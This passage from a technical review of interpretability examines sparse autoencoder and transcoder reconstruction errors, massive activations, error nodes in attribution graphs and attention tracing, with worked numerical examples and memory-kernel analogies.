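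If one keeps a few quantities at every position, the memory weight depends on the layer and position where an influence starts as well as those where it ends. For example, a kept quantity at position 5 may alter a discarded one at the same position in the next layer, and attention may later carry the effect to a kept quantity at position 20. At the hundredth position, after ten layers, the relevant history can include 1,000 earlier vectors.

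Attention can resemble a memory kernel because it sums over the past. *Path-Measure Dynamics of Attention-Driven World Models* (2026) examines this resemblance for a model whose context is its own past trajectory. Attention takes the form of a memory kernel if its weights split into one factor that depends only on the time lag and another that depends only on the content of the past state. The paper does not show that attention layers satisfy this condition in general. Violating it is often useful in trained attention, since the word that matters may be three positions back in one sentence and thirty in another. Attention also differs in principle from a Mori–Zwanzig memory term, because it belongs to the full dynamics of the network, whereas the memory term appears only after someone discards part of the state.

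### Can one position summarise the text so far?

A history over positions would be unnecessary if the vector at the latest position contained everything relevant about the earlier text. Recurrent networks work this way by design. Transformers can attend to all the earlier tokens, so they do not need such a summary.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested recurrent networks and transformers on a counting task. After seeing up to 20 demonstration tokens and a trigger, the network had to produce as many response tokens as there had been demonstration tokens, then stop. The recurrent networks developed an internal count that rose during the demonstration and fell during the response. To test whether two-layer transformers did the same, the researchers replaced the first layer's output at the latest position with the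 corresponding vector from another sequence. If this vector had held a running count, the transformer would have continued from the other sequence's count. In about 96 per cent of trials, it continued as if nothing had changed.

These transformers instead computed the count from scratch at every step, in effect adding one for each demonstration token and subtracting one for each response token. Some also relied on the tokens' positions. When the researchers inserted filler tokens so that position no longer revealed the count, the evidence for summation became stronger.

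Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer needs one attention layer for each step if it updates a running state token by token. Position 2 can use the state from position 1 only after a layer has computed it, and position 3 then needs another layer. Two layers therefore cannot maintain a running count up to 20. The proof does not rule out running states in deeper models, at least over short stretches. A model can also get around the limit by writing intermediate results into its own text, which then become new input.

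Whether a short summary exists also depends on the text. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences, each governed by a hidden task such as the probabilities of a loaded die. They averaged the activations over all sequences with the same task and latest token, which is a projection of Zwanzig's kind. At the end of a long sequence, these averages explained more than 91 per cent of the variation in the activations, at every reported layer and for all three types of task. When each token depended on up to ten earlier ones, the summary still worked if it included those tokens.

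It failed for sequences that hid a string of 20 balanced brackets among random tokens. The hidden string and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation at points where a bracket had to match a distant one, but almost all of it elsewhere. The running count of unclosed brackets, which a person might use to check the string, left 58 to 84 per cent unexplained, while the complete sequence of brackets so far left only about 3 per cent. So the activations had kept the relevant history, but no short description of the recent tokens could replace it.

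A good summary at one layer may also be poor at another. For sequences in which each token depends on the previous one, Yan and colleagues tried a simpler description, the sum of a contribution from the task and one from the latest token. It fitted the early layers well, but in the last of the six layers, about half of the variation that task and token explained came from the interaction between them, which a sum cannot represent. This is a practical reason to let the projection vary with depth, as Venturi and Li's equation does.

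These percentages measure how much a summary leaves out, but not whether the omitted part affects the output. To test this, Yan and colleagues intervened on networks trained mostly on three common tasks, with many rare ones mixed in. They searched for a few directions outside the space that represents the common tasks and subtracted more than the full activation along them. This removed 2 to 4 per cent of the networks' improvement from context on the common tasks, but between 85 and almost 100 per cent on tasks absent from training. A reduced description fitted to the common tasks could have discarded these directions with little visible error, but would then have failed on the unfamiliar tasks.

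## Reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders

Yan and colleagues could test their summaries because they had written the hidden tasks into the training text. For a model trained on ordinary text, nobody has a list of the quantities that matter, so researchers learn the resolved variables from the activations, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This discards the reconstruction error. To treat an SAE as a reduced description, we therefore need to know how large the error is, whether it affects the model, and what it consists of.

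### The error and its two measures

The latents z, the reconstruction ĥ and the error e follow from the activations h:

z = σ(W(h − c) + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

e = h − ĥ

Training sets the matrices W and D and the vectors b and c. The function σ makes most latents zero. In an early version, σ replaces negative entries with zero, and training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents. This penalty also makes the active latents too small, an effect called shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids the penalty by keeping only the k largest entries, a method called TopK. Another version, JumpReLU, keeps every entry above a learned threshold.

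A small example shows two ways an error can arise. Let h have two entries, let the columns of D be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the encoder take the dot product of h with each column. For h = (3, 1), the candidate latents are 3, 1 and 2.6. If only the largest stays active, the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 1), because the SAE has left out the second entry of h. If the two largest stay active, the reconstruction is (4.56, 2.08) and the error is (−1.56, −1.08), almost twice as large. Latents of 2.25 and 1.25 on the same two columns would reconstruct h exactly, but this encoder doesn't account for the overlap between them.

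Training would adjust W, but no single W is right for every case. The first latent should equal the first entry of h when the second latent is also active. When the third latent is active instead, the first latent should equal the first entry of h minus 0.75 times the second entry.

The usual measure of the error's size is the fraction of variance unexplained:

mean of |h − ĥ|² / mean of |h − h̄|²

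where h̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 1, and a perfect one would score 0.

The other common measure is the rise in the model's cross-entropy loss when ĥ replaces h. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. A rise of 0.08 means that the geometric mean of this probability falls by about 8 per cent.

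Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage of "loss recovered", where 0 per cent is the loss after setting the activations to zero and 100 per cent is the normal loss. This percentage overstates the SAE's quality, because the model barely works when one layer's activations are set to zero. When Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss, but the resulting loss was that expected of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computation.

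### A constant in the scaling law

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes to find out how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows. For GPT-4, they fitted the fraction of variance unexplained with n latents, of which k are active, by

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first part shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second depends only on k. With 32 active latents, the formula gives these values:

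| Latents in the dictionary | Shrinking part | Constant part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 17 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Allowing 128 active latents lowers the constant only to 0.18. Gao and colleagues were not sure that there should be a constant, but including one clearly improved their fits. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can hardly learn. In support, Shi and colleagues report that doubling the number of latents reduces the error by about 16 per cent on activations of GPT-2 small, an early and much smaller language model, but by only about 3 per cent on random Gaussian data of the same dimension.

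The constant describes dictionaries of the sizes that people can train, and even there it depends on extrapolating a fitted curve, so it is not a proven lower limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having one for every possible direction, although such a dictionary would explain nothing.

### SAE errors and random errors

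Losing a fifth of the variance might be harmless if the model made no use of it. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small by replacing activations with either their SAE reconstructions or random points as far from the originals as the reconstructions were. Gurnee measured the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all possible next tokens of p ln(p/q), where p is the original probability and q the new one. The SAE errors raised the divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of equal size. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological because training had made them small without making their effect on predictions correspondingly small.

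However, a random direction is a weak baseline. The activations of GPT-2 small have 768 entries, so a random error of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.04 along any given direction. Most of the random error lies in directions along which activations rarely vary and to which later layers may not respond.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the experiment with more realistic errors. They took the difference between two activations from unrelated places in the text, scaled it to the length of the SAE error, and added it to the original activation. They also did this with artificial activations that had the same means and correlations as real ones. Both replacements changed the predictions about as much as the SAE errors did, although the match varied considerably between layers and was closest at the sixth of the twelve.

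The choice of two unrelated activations matters because moving the original activation towards another one partly erases the original, which changes the predictions more than adding something new does. Lee and Heimersheim therefore see a flaw in an earlier comparison by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), which moved the activation in this way.

Their reply resolves the puzzle, but SAE errors still matter because, although they are no worse than typical differences between real activations, the model uses such differences to tell one text from another. In the two-variable example, the discarded variable likewise acts on the resolved one, with a factor of 0.5. Agreement on average also does not make SAE errors random, because each one is completely determined by its activation, while the substitute errors were unrelated to the activations they disturbed.

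The effect also depends on more than the error's size, so an SAE can have a large reconstruction error and still barely change the model's predictions. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the SAE errors step by step, the predictions at first hardly changed, then changed roughly in proportion to the length. For SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activations, the change in predictions stayed small until the error reached a length of about 50, then rose steeply. Two real activations at that layer are typically about 82 apart.

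The latents alone also don't capture what makes an activation realistic. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built by adding up latents with realistic statistics. Real activations are surrounded by a plateau, a region in which small changes have almost no effect on the output. The artificial activations had no such plateau, so they were still missing something about how latents combine.

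### Predicting the error from the activations

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked how much of the error a simple formula can predict. They used publicly released SAEs for three language models, Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

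One regression on the activations explained between 70 and 95 per cent of the variation in the squared size of the error, with the lowest values in the first and last layers. Simpler predictors, such as the number of active latents or the size of the activation, explained much less.

We would expect this if the error consisted of features the dictionary had not learned. Suppose two missing features point in perpendicular directions, and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength, 2 for one and 3 for the other. The squared error is then 0, 4, 9 or 13, which is the sum of one contribution per feature. A linear regression can compute this sum from the activations.

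Another regression predicted the error vector itself. The variance it explained, averaged over the vector's entries, ranged from 15 to 72 per cent and was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents. As Shi and colleagues warn, this average is not the share of the total error explained. If one entry has variance 9 and is unpredictable, while another has variance 1 and is perfectly predictable, the average is 50 per cent but the regression explains only 10 per cent of the total.

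Engels and colleagues use the term "nonlinear error" for the part that the second regression does not explain. In the middle layers, its share of the activations' variance stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries widened with the number of active latents fixed, and only the linear part shrank. In other layers the nonlinear part also fell somewhat. For layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, Shi and colleagues give the fitted total error as 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. The total is 0.31 for 16,000 latents, of which the constant makes up 60 per cent, and 0.22 for a million, of which it makes up 85 per cent.

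The nonlinear error is the residual from a linear regression of the error e = h − ĥ on the activations h. Regressing h on itself leaves no residual, so the nonlinear error is minus the part of the reconstruction ĥ that is not a linear function of h. A purely linear method, such as keeping the 64 directions with the most variance, would have no nonlinear error however poor its reconstruction. An SAE must have some unless its reconstruction is perfect or it behaves linearly on the data, because choosing which latents are active is a nonlinear step.

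Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the nonlinear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points easier for a language model to describe. Both differences are in the expected direction but small, and even the supposedly missing features in the linear part were hard to learn.

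Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error hurt the model's performance. Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps a slightly larger benefit from the linear part.

Choosing the latents with a slower search method, while keeping the same dictionary, cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Information from earlier in the network helped more. The activations at layer 20 are the sum of the layer 19 activations, an attention update and a feed-forward update. SAE reconstructions of these three terms predicted 6 to 10 per cent of the total error at layer 20 and 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear part.

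This result is the closest match to the factor 0.2 in the two-variable example, through which the resolved variable affects the discarded one. It does not yet demonstrate memory, because the latents at layer 20 might already contain the same information, and any test for memory has to rule that out. The reconstruction at layer 20 predicted 50 per cent of the nonlinear error, but Engels and colleagues caution that this figure may mislead because the nonlinear error contains that reconstruction by definition.

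### The activations contain more than the latents

The figures of 15 to 72 per cent come from predicting the error e from h, the full vector of activations. Since h is the sum of the reconstruction and the error, the predictor already includes what it is used to predict. The figures may show that the error has a simple structure, but they do not show that it can be predicted from the latents alone, which is what matters in a Mori–Zwanzig setting.

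The two kinds of predictability can differ completely. Suppose an SAE ignores one direction of the activations, and the values along it are independent of all the latents. The error then equals the activation in that direction, so a regression on h predicts it perfectly, while a regression on z predicts none of its variance.

Training pushes the part of the error that is linearly predictable from the latents towards zero. If D and c minimise the squared error for the given latents, the error is uncorrelated with each latent, just as the errors of an ordinary regression are uncorrelated with its predictors. Adding a weighted sum of the latents then cannot improve the reconstruction, but adding a nonlinear function of them, such as one containing the product of two latents, might. Such a function would belong in the Markov term because it depends only on the present latents, and only the error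 it failed to predict would count as discarded.

### Massive activations

All these percentages depend on what counts as variance, and in many models most of it lies along one direction. Early layers write extremely large values into a few entries of the activation vector at certain tokens, often the first token of a text. Later attention layers attend to these tokens when no other token is useful. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these massive activations put between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models along a single direction.

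An SAE rebuilds this direction almost perfectly. If w is its share of the variance, the unexplained fraction of everything else is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported figure. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, w is 99.888 per cent and the factor is about 890. An SAE that explained 99.96 per cent of the variance missed 33.0 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction, which Delisle and Tan call the content. The table compares four of the models, each with an SAE that has 64 active latents:

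| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | Total variance missed | Content variance missed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The SAE for Qwen is 180 times as accurate as the one for Gemma by the usual measure, but inserting it raises the model's loss more. Content variance predicts the rise in loss better here, but imperfectly, because GPT-2 loses much less content than Gemma and its loss rises about as much.

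The dominant direction also uses up latents. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the GPT-2 and Qwen SAEs represented features that partly point along it. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In Qwen, this reduced the content error by 34 per cent and the rise in loss by 44 per cent. In the other models, the content error fell by only 1 to 5 per cent.

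Removing the dominant direction before training had a larger effect on which latents the SAE learned. Many combinations of features can add up to that direction, and training runs with different random starts found different combinations. For GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the predictions had no counterpart in another run. With the direction removed, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top 50 recurred between runs in every affected model. This matters when latents are treated as resolved variables, because without the removal the most influential variables depend partly on the random start.

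Massive activations affect some published figures more than others. For the SAEs that Google released for Gemma 2 and the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1, which Engels and colleagues used, the content error is only 2 to 5 per cent larger than the total, so their results probably do not depend on massive activations. The same is true of Gao and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2, but only because Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to the same length before measuring the error. Without the rescaling, the content error of one of these SAEs is 10.9 times the total. For a newer set of SAEs for Qwen models, the content error is typically 99 times the total, but only about 1.03 times the total when the roughly 0.8 per cent of tokens with extreme activations are left out.

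Figures from different studies can also measure different things. Shi and colleagues found three meanings of "dark matter" in the literature: the share of activation variance that an SAE misses, the share of influence that passes through error nodes in a circuit diagram, and the share of prompts for which researchers found no satisfying explanation. There is no way to convert one of these figures into another. Anthropic reported that SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the activation variance in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, but this does not imply that they explained 65 per cent of the model's behaviour.

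### What the error may consist of

The most optimistic explanation is that SAEs miss rare features, which a larger or better-trained dictionary would eventually contain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* gives the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, which can list all the boroughs of London, although a dictionary with 34 million latents had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Such gaps can exist even when an SAE explains most of the variance. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs trained on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. The SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent.

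If rare features cause the error, an SAE should do better when it has fewer subjects to cover. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained SAEs for Gemma 2 only on medical questions and answers, using about 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Google's general-purpose ones with similar numbers of latents. Linear regression also predicted their error less well. This is good evidence that missing features make up much of the linear part of the error. It is weaker evidence about the nonlinear part, which made up a larger share of the error that remained.

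Any sparse dictionary has difficulty representing dense structure. If the activations contain noise that varies independently in thousands of directions, an SAE with 64 active latents leaves most of it in the error, because it can specify only 64 numbers and a choice of directions. A feature that is active on nearly every token causes a milder problem by taking up one of those 64 latents almost all the time. The constant in Gao and colleagues' fitted curve is consistent with dense structure, but it could equally come from very rare features if the error keeps falling more slowly than the curve suggests.

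Some features are curved instead of dense. In several models, the days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two numbers to describe. An SAE may cover the circle with latents that each respond to a short arc. With one latent active at a time, eight evenly spaced latents miss 5 per cent of the variance of a uniformly filled circle, and sixteen miss 1.3 per cent. If two latents may be active together, four at right angles could describe the circle exactly. Curvature can thus lead an SAE to use more latents than it needs, but as Shi and colleagues note, it does not by itself produce an error that persists however wide the dictionary is.

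Finally, the SAE can introduce errors itself, as in the example where two active latents did worse than one. Other examples are shrinkage and latents that never become active, which reduce the dictionary's effective size. Engels and colleagues propose that the total error is the sum of missing features, dense structure and introduced errors, and that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced errors. To test this, they used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations, whose true features they knew. They hid some latents from the dictionary and added random noise either to the activations, to imitate dense structure, or to the SAE's output, to imitate introduced errors. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added.

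The test shows that the method can work if real activations resemble sums of SAE latents. With sums of random directions instead, it failed even without added noise. The proposed explanation also fits poorly with the slower search for latents, which chose better latents but barely reduced the nonlinear error. If the encoder's mistakes caused most of that error, it should have fallen further. The explanation could still hold if the mistakes are in the dictionary's directions, or if the limit on active latents makes them unavoidable.

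These explanations are compatible, and current evidence does not show how much each contributes. Larger or more specialised dictionaries could capture missing features, and better training could reduce introduced errors. For dense structure, Engels and colleagues suggest adding a few directions that are exempt from the sparsity limit. Delisle and Tan's method is the simplest case, adding a single direction, and it removed a third of the content error in Qwen. The reasoning is the same as for adding a slow quantity to the resolved variables of a fluid.

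## Error nodes in replacement models

To trace how a model arrives at an answer, researchers draw a circuit, a diagram of the latents that matter for one behaviour and their effects on each other. The dictionaries that define these latents leave a reconstruction error, which researchers add as an error node to keep the diagram accurate.

### The error as part of a circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. In each layer they trained one SAE on the output of attention, one on the output of the MLP (the feed-forward block that processes each position separately), and one on the residual stream (the vector that the skip connections carry from layer to layer). The errors made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance.

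To find out which nodes matter, they compared pairs of texts such as "The teacher", where the next word should be "is", and "The teachers", where it should be "are". They gave one node in the first text the value it has in the second, and measured how far this shifted the log probabilities from "is" towards "are". They estimated most of these shifts from gradients, because rerunning the model for every node would take too long. The circuit consists of the nodes with large effects.

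Marks and colleagues then fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the model's performance at matching verbs to subjects, while a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. This comparison favours the latents, because an error node holds a whole vector and a neuron holds one number. They therefore also tested the circuit without error nodes. Performance collapsed when they removed the residual stream errors, but removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with a different way of estimating effects. This is probably because everything one layer passes to the next at the same position goes through the residual stream, whereas an MLP's error is only part of one update.

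But the errors could not do the task alone. When the researchers removed a few important latents and left every error in place, the model could no longer match verbs to subjects. An incomplete circuit can also be useful. One classifier had learned to guess professions from gender. A person judged 55 of the 67 latents in its circuit irrelevant to the profession, and removing them raised the classifier's accuracy on its lowest-scoring group from 24 to 76 per cent.

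### Transcoders and the full replacement model

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, but not the computation that produces the activations at the next point. The MLP in between is nonlinear, so one latent's effect through it depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this difficulty by predicting the MLP's output from its input, again with a few active latents. It replaces the MLP's nonlinear step, and its latents read and write along fixed directions.

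Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer version at Anthropic. Its latents contribute to the output of the MLP in their own layer and in all later ones. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, the latents z(l) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(l) are

z(l) = σ(W(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) z(1) + D(2→l) z(2) + … + D(l→l) z(l)

A per-layer transcoder has only the last term of the sum. The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent. The error for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7 per cent with 30 million latents.

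The full replacement model uses these predictions in place of every MLP at once and leaves attention unchanged. Each transcoder then receives inputs distorted by earlier errors, unlike those it was trained on. To exclude trivial cases, Ameisen and colleagues tested the 18-layer version on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in half of these cases.

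### The local replacement model

To study a prompt, the researchers run the original model on it, record the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and add these errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, and the denominators the model uses to rescale its activations. The resulting local replacement model reproduces all the original activations and outputs exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the errors were recorded on it.

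The two-variable example from the beginning shows what goes wrong elsewhere. Let a stand for the latents and copy the contribution of b from the original run, which is 0.25, 0.25 and 0.275 in the first three steps. Adding these constants to a gives 1.25, 1.5 and 1.775, exactly as in the full system. Now intervene by starting from a = 2 instead of 1, with the same b(0):

| Step | True a | a with copied errors |
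|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.035 | 2.775 |

The first step is still right because b has not yet responded. After that, the larger a raises b, but the copied constants stay the same. They leave out the memory term, which contains the rule for how b responds to a. The local replacement model has no such rule either. Its error nodes affect later latents but receive no input, although in the original model the errors depend on everything that came before.

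In a network, the error also depends on the present input. Suppose an MLP computes x² and its transcoder computes 2x. At x = 3 the error is 3, and the local model adds it as a constant, so it computes 2x + 3 and gets the correct value, 9. If an intervention raises x to 4, the true output is 16 but the local model gives 11. Ameisen and colleagues liken their construction to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and worse further away. But a first-order Taylor approximation would also match the true slope at x = 3, which is 6, while the local model's slope is still 2.

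### How much influence passes through error nodes

Once attention is frozen, the input to each latent is exactly a sum of contributions from earlier latents, prompt tokens and error nodes. An attribution graph displays these contributions. To measure the role of the errors, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the contributions and scale each node's inputs to sum to 1. One can then trace influence backwards from the output, dividing it among the inputs of each node, until all of it ends at tokens or error nodes.

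The replacement score is the share that ends at tokens. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come directly from errors, with more weight for influential nodes. For the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents in each case, the averages were:

| Transcoder | Completeness score | Average path length | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.61 |
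| Per-layer | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.37 |

Error nodes are therefore the source of 39 per cent of the influence with the cross-layer transcoder and 63 per cent with the per-layer ones. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because shorter paths pass through fewer error nodes, and a rough calculation supports them. With the cross-layer transcoder, if 80 per cent of the influence survives each step, then 0.8^2.3, or 60 per cent, survives an average path of 2.3 steps. With the per-layer transcoders, 78 per cent survival over 3.7 steps gives 0.78^3.7, or 40 per cent. Both results are close to the measured scores, so nearly all of the improvement comes from shorter paths rather than smaller errors at each step. It is a real improvement only if the original model's computation follows equally short paths.

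The graphs people read are less complete than these averages, because researchers remove weak nodes to make the graphs legible and count the removed nodes as errors. In one example, the completeness score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55.

Error nodes can also hide the whole mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, the model refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. According to Shi and colleagues, Anthropic judged its graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts it tried in its companion study of this model.

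### Perturbation tests

A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and one can test it by changing latents in that model. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a final digit of 6, it answered 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

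On 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent. Part of this agreement is built in, because with attention frozen, a direct effect between two latents is almost certain to appear as predicted. Only effects that pass through other latents really test the graph. The researchers often had to push latents to negative values to change an answer, because setting them to zero was not enough. They suspect that their interventions capture the underlying mechanisms only partly.

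A harder test introduces the same disturbance into the local replacement model and the original, and compares all the resulting changes. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the local model had the size of the changes about right but their direction partly wrong. Over further layers the discrepancies grew, as in the table for a and b, and the sizes became badly wrong too. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators cause the errors in size.

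Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. A smaller error on the original prompt evidently does not ensure a better response to an intervention, which casts doubt on scaling up as a solution.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It compares the slopes of transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace, across all inputs and outputs. The agreement came mostly from latents that nearly duplicate a single MLP neuron in both the direction they read and the direction they write. In late layers of Google's Gemma models, these latents account for 58 to 83 per cent of all latent activations. The other latents improve the reconstruction, but their slopes match the MLP's poorly, much as 2x equals x² at x = 2 but has only half its slope there.

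They also built a replacement model using only the most active neurons, followed by a trained linear map. It reproduced the original predictions better than transcoders did, despite a larger reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not use the linear map, had found that neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore has little effect on the output, which fits the earlier finding that the size of an SAE's error poorly predicts its effect.

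### Smaller errors and a different remainder

Later replacement models have higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 for GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Its transcoders explain only 70 to 80 per cent of the variance, so unusually accurate reconstruction does not account for the better graph scores. The models and prompts differ from Anthropic's, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

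The method also works outside language. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that the transcoders typically explain 89 to 95 per cent of the variance in image classifiers, with the largest errors in the middle layers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaces attention as well as the MLPs, and each replacement explains more than 60 per cent of the variance. These figures are for reconstruction on ordinary inputs, where the original activations are available for comparison.

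*ReSAE* (2026) aims to let researchers edit several layers at once without accumulating error. Errors compound when SAEs at several layers repeatedly encode the same information, so *ReSAE* fits a linear prediction of each chosen layer's activations from those of the previous chosen layer, and trains the SAE only on what this prediction misses.

A more radical change is to decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The remainder is a fixed matrix Δ, which contributes Δx for any input x. Unlike a copied error, its contribution is known on every prompt and after every intervention.

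They tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Leaving out Δ raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. But interpretation requires using few pieces at a time. Keeping only the pieces with some estimated importance, about 205 of 10,000 per position, raised the loss to 2.94. When they replaced all four MLPs, their method did less damage than either kind of transcoder with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods on the same objective.

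Removing the pieces classed as unimportant can also change the model's predictions substantially. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging way to remove them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. This search is possible because the formula for the remainder is known, but the remainder can still be too large to ignore.

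### Tracing attention

Frozen attention patterns leave another gap. When a text about visiting Aunt Sally ends with a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original kind of graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, has the same limitation.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) fill part of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Before normalisation, an attention score is a product of two vectors, one from the position that attends and one from the position it attends to. They write each vector as a sum of latents, a constant and an error, then multiply out to get a contribution from every pair of terms. In the example, latents for the name of an aunt or uncle were important at both positions. When they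 weakened these latents at the first "Sally", only where attention used them, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead.

The researchers had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all attention heads, each of which computes one attention pattern. They needed fewer than half as many interventions when they froze the remaining heads, so they think other heads compensate when some stop attending. A local replacement model with frozen attention cannot show this compensation.

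Kamath and colleagues tried sparse replacements for the attention layers and SAEs on their outputs, but errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs. They therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, which meant giving up linear effects through the MLPs. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they found latents that mark the correct answer and steer attention towards it, but error nodes obscured how the model had recognised that answer.

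Other researchers try to make attention easier to read. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that its attention becomes sparse. For a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", five attention connections carried 80 per cent of the influence from latents for "large" to the answer "small". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses no SAE to find the directions that attention matches, so it avoids an SAE's reconstruction error.

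### Cross-layer transcoders and memory kernels

The formula for a cross-layer transcoder resembles a Mori–Zwanzig equation. The term D(l→l) z(l) depends on the current layer's latents, like a Markov term. The other terms add contributions from earlier layers' latents, with weights that depend on both layers, as in the layer-wise memory equation. For the 18-layer model, which has 17 MLPs, there are 17 matrices D(l→l) and 136 that connect different layers. The error takes the place of the noise term. This is only an analogy, and Ameisen and colleagues justify their design on other grounds, mainly that it gives shorter and more readable graphs.

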